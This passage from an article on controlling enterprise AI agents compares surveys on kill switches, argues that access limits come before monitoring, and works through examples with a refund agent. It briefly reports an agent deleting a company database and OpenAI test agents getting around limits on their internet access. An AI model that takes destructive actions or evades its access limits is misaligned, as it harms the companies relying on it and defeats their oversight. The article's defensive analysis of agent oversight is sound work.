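Other surveys used different questions. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026) covers a Salt Security survey. Kiteworks asked about a "kill switch", a control that terminates an agent, in its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) and in an earlier forecast, *Data Security and Compliance Risk*.

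| Sponsor | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cequence Security | 202 | Can detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes | 32.2% |
| Salt Security | More than 380 | Can automatically interrupt an agent that behaves unexpectedly | 17.5% |
| Kiteworks, annual survey | 459 | Have formally deployed an AI kill switch | 30% |
| Kiteworks, earlier forecast | 225 | Have an AI kill switch | 40% |

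The results consistently show that most organisations lack a fast way to stop an agent, but not precisely how many. The share with a kill switch was 40% in one Kiteworks survey and 30% in a later one, but the surveys had different respondents, so the difference isn't evidence of a decline. The 30% is also a share of all respondents, only 64% of whom had deployed AI in production. If all the kill switches belonged to those organisations, 47% of them would have one.

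All these answers are self-reported and may be too generous. In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the minimum permissions as a rule. A timed drill would give a CISO a more reliable answer.

### Should limits come before warnings?

Frank Balonis, who heads security at Kiteworks, argues in an article for TechInformed that companies have invested more in watching agents than in being able to stop them, and that monitoring alone is not enough. In an earlier Kiteworks survey, 58% of companies monitored their AI systems and 59% had people review the systems' work, but 40% had a kill switch. Balonis also cites a report by the security firm CrowdStrike in which the fastest criminal intruder took 27 seconds to move beyond the first system. That figure covers intrusions in general, but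 a company's own agent can be just as quick. PocketOS's founder says an agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds.

Kiteworks sells products that control access to data, so Balonis has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on the surveys. Suppose an intruder uses the refund agent's login to read 1,000 customer files a minute. The intruder will have read 30,000 files if an analyst cuts off access after 30 minutes, or 1,000 if software does it after one minute. If the login can open only the files of customers with open cases, perhaps 200 at a time, the intruder can read no more than 200 in the first minute, even if no alarm sounds.

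The limits have to be in the software that grants access, not in the agent's instructions. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services and SANS regard instructions in a prompt as suggestions. They recommend "default-deny", under which an agent can do only what someone has explicitly allowed.

The main reason to monitor an agent is that it can do a lot of harm without exceeding its permissions. The refund agent must be able to pay refunds, so access rules will not stop it from paying the wrong ones. If the retailer shortened its refund window without updating the agent's policy document, an agent handling 10,000 requests a day would approve about 1,200 refunds a day that it should refuse. The retailer would pay about 2,400 of them if a weekly sample happened to reveal the error after two days, and about 36,000 if nobody noticed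 for a month. A rule in the payment service could block refunds on older purchases, but whoever forgot to update the policy document could forget to update that rule too.

Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which stops individual outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which examines data from days or weeks of use for problems such as drift. Limits also need monitoring. OpenAI's test agents got around the limits on their internet access, and such a failure can go unnoticed if nobody checks for it.

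The speed of the harm is therefore a better basis for choosing between limits and warnings than a general preference for either. For harm that takes seconds, permissions and automatic blocks should come first, because a person will usually respond too late. For errors that build up over days within the agent's normal authority, regularly checking its decisions is often the only practical defence. Removing permissions an agent never uses is worth doing in either case.

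Some tasks may not need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partner agencies suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, since these solutions may carry less risk. The retailer could use an ordinary fixed rule to pay small refunds when the order number and the returned item match. If the rule could handle 6,000 of the 10,000 daily runs, and those runs accounted for only five of the 50 failures, the agent would be left with 4,000 runs. On those, the looser threshold would give about 32 true alarms and 198 false ones. Precision would double to about 14%, and review would take 19 hours a day instead of 44.
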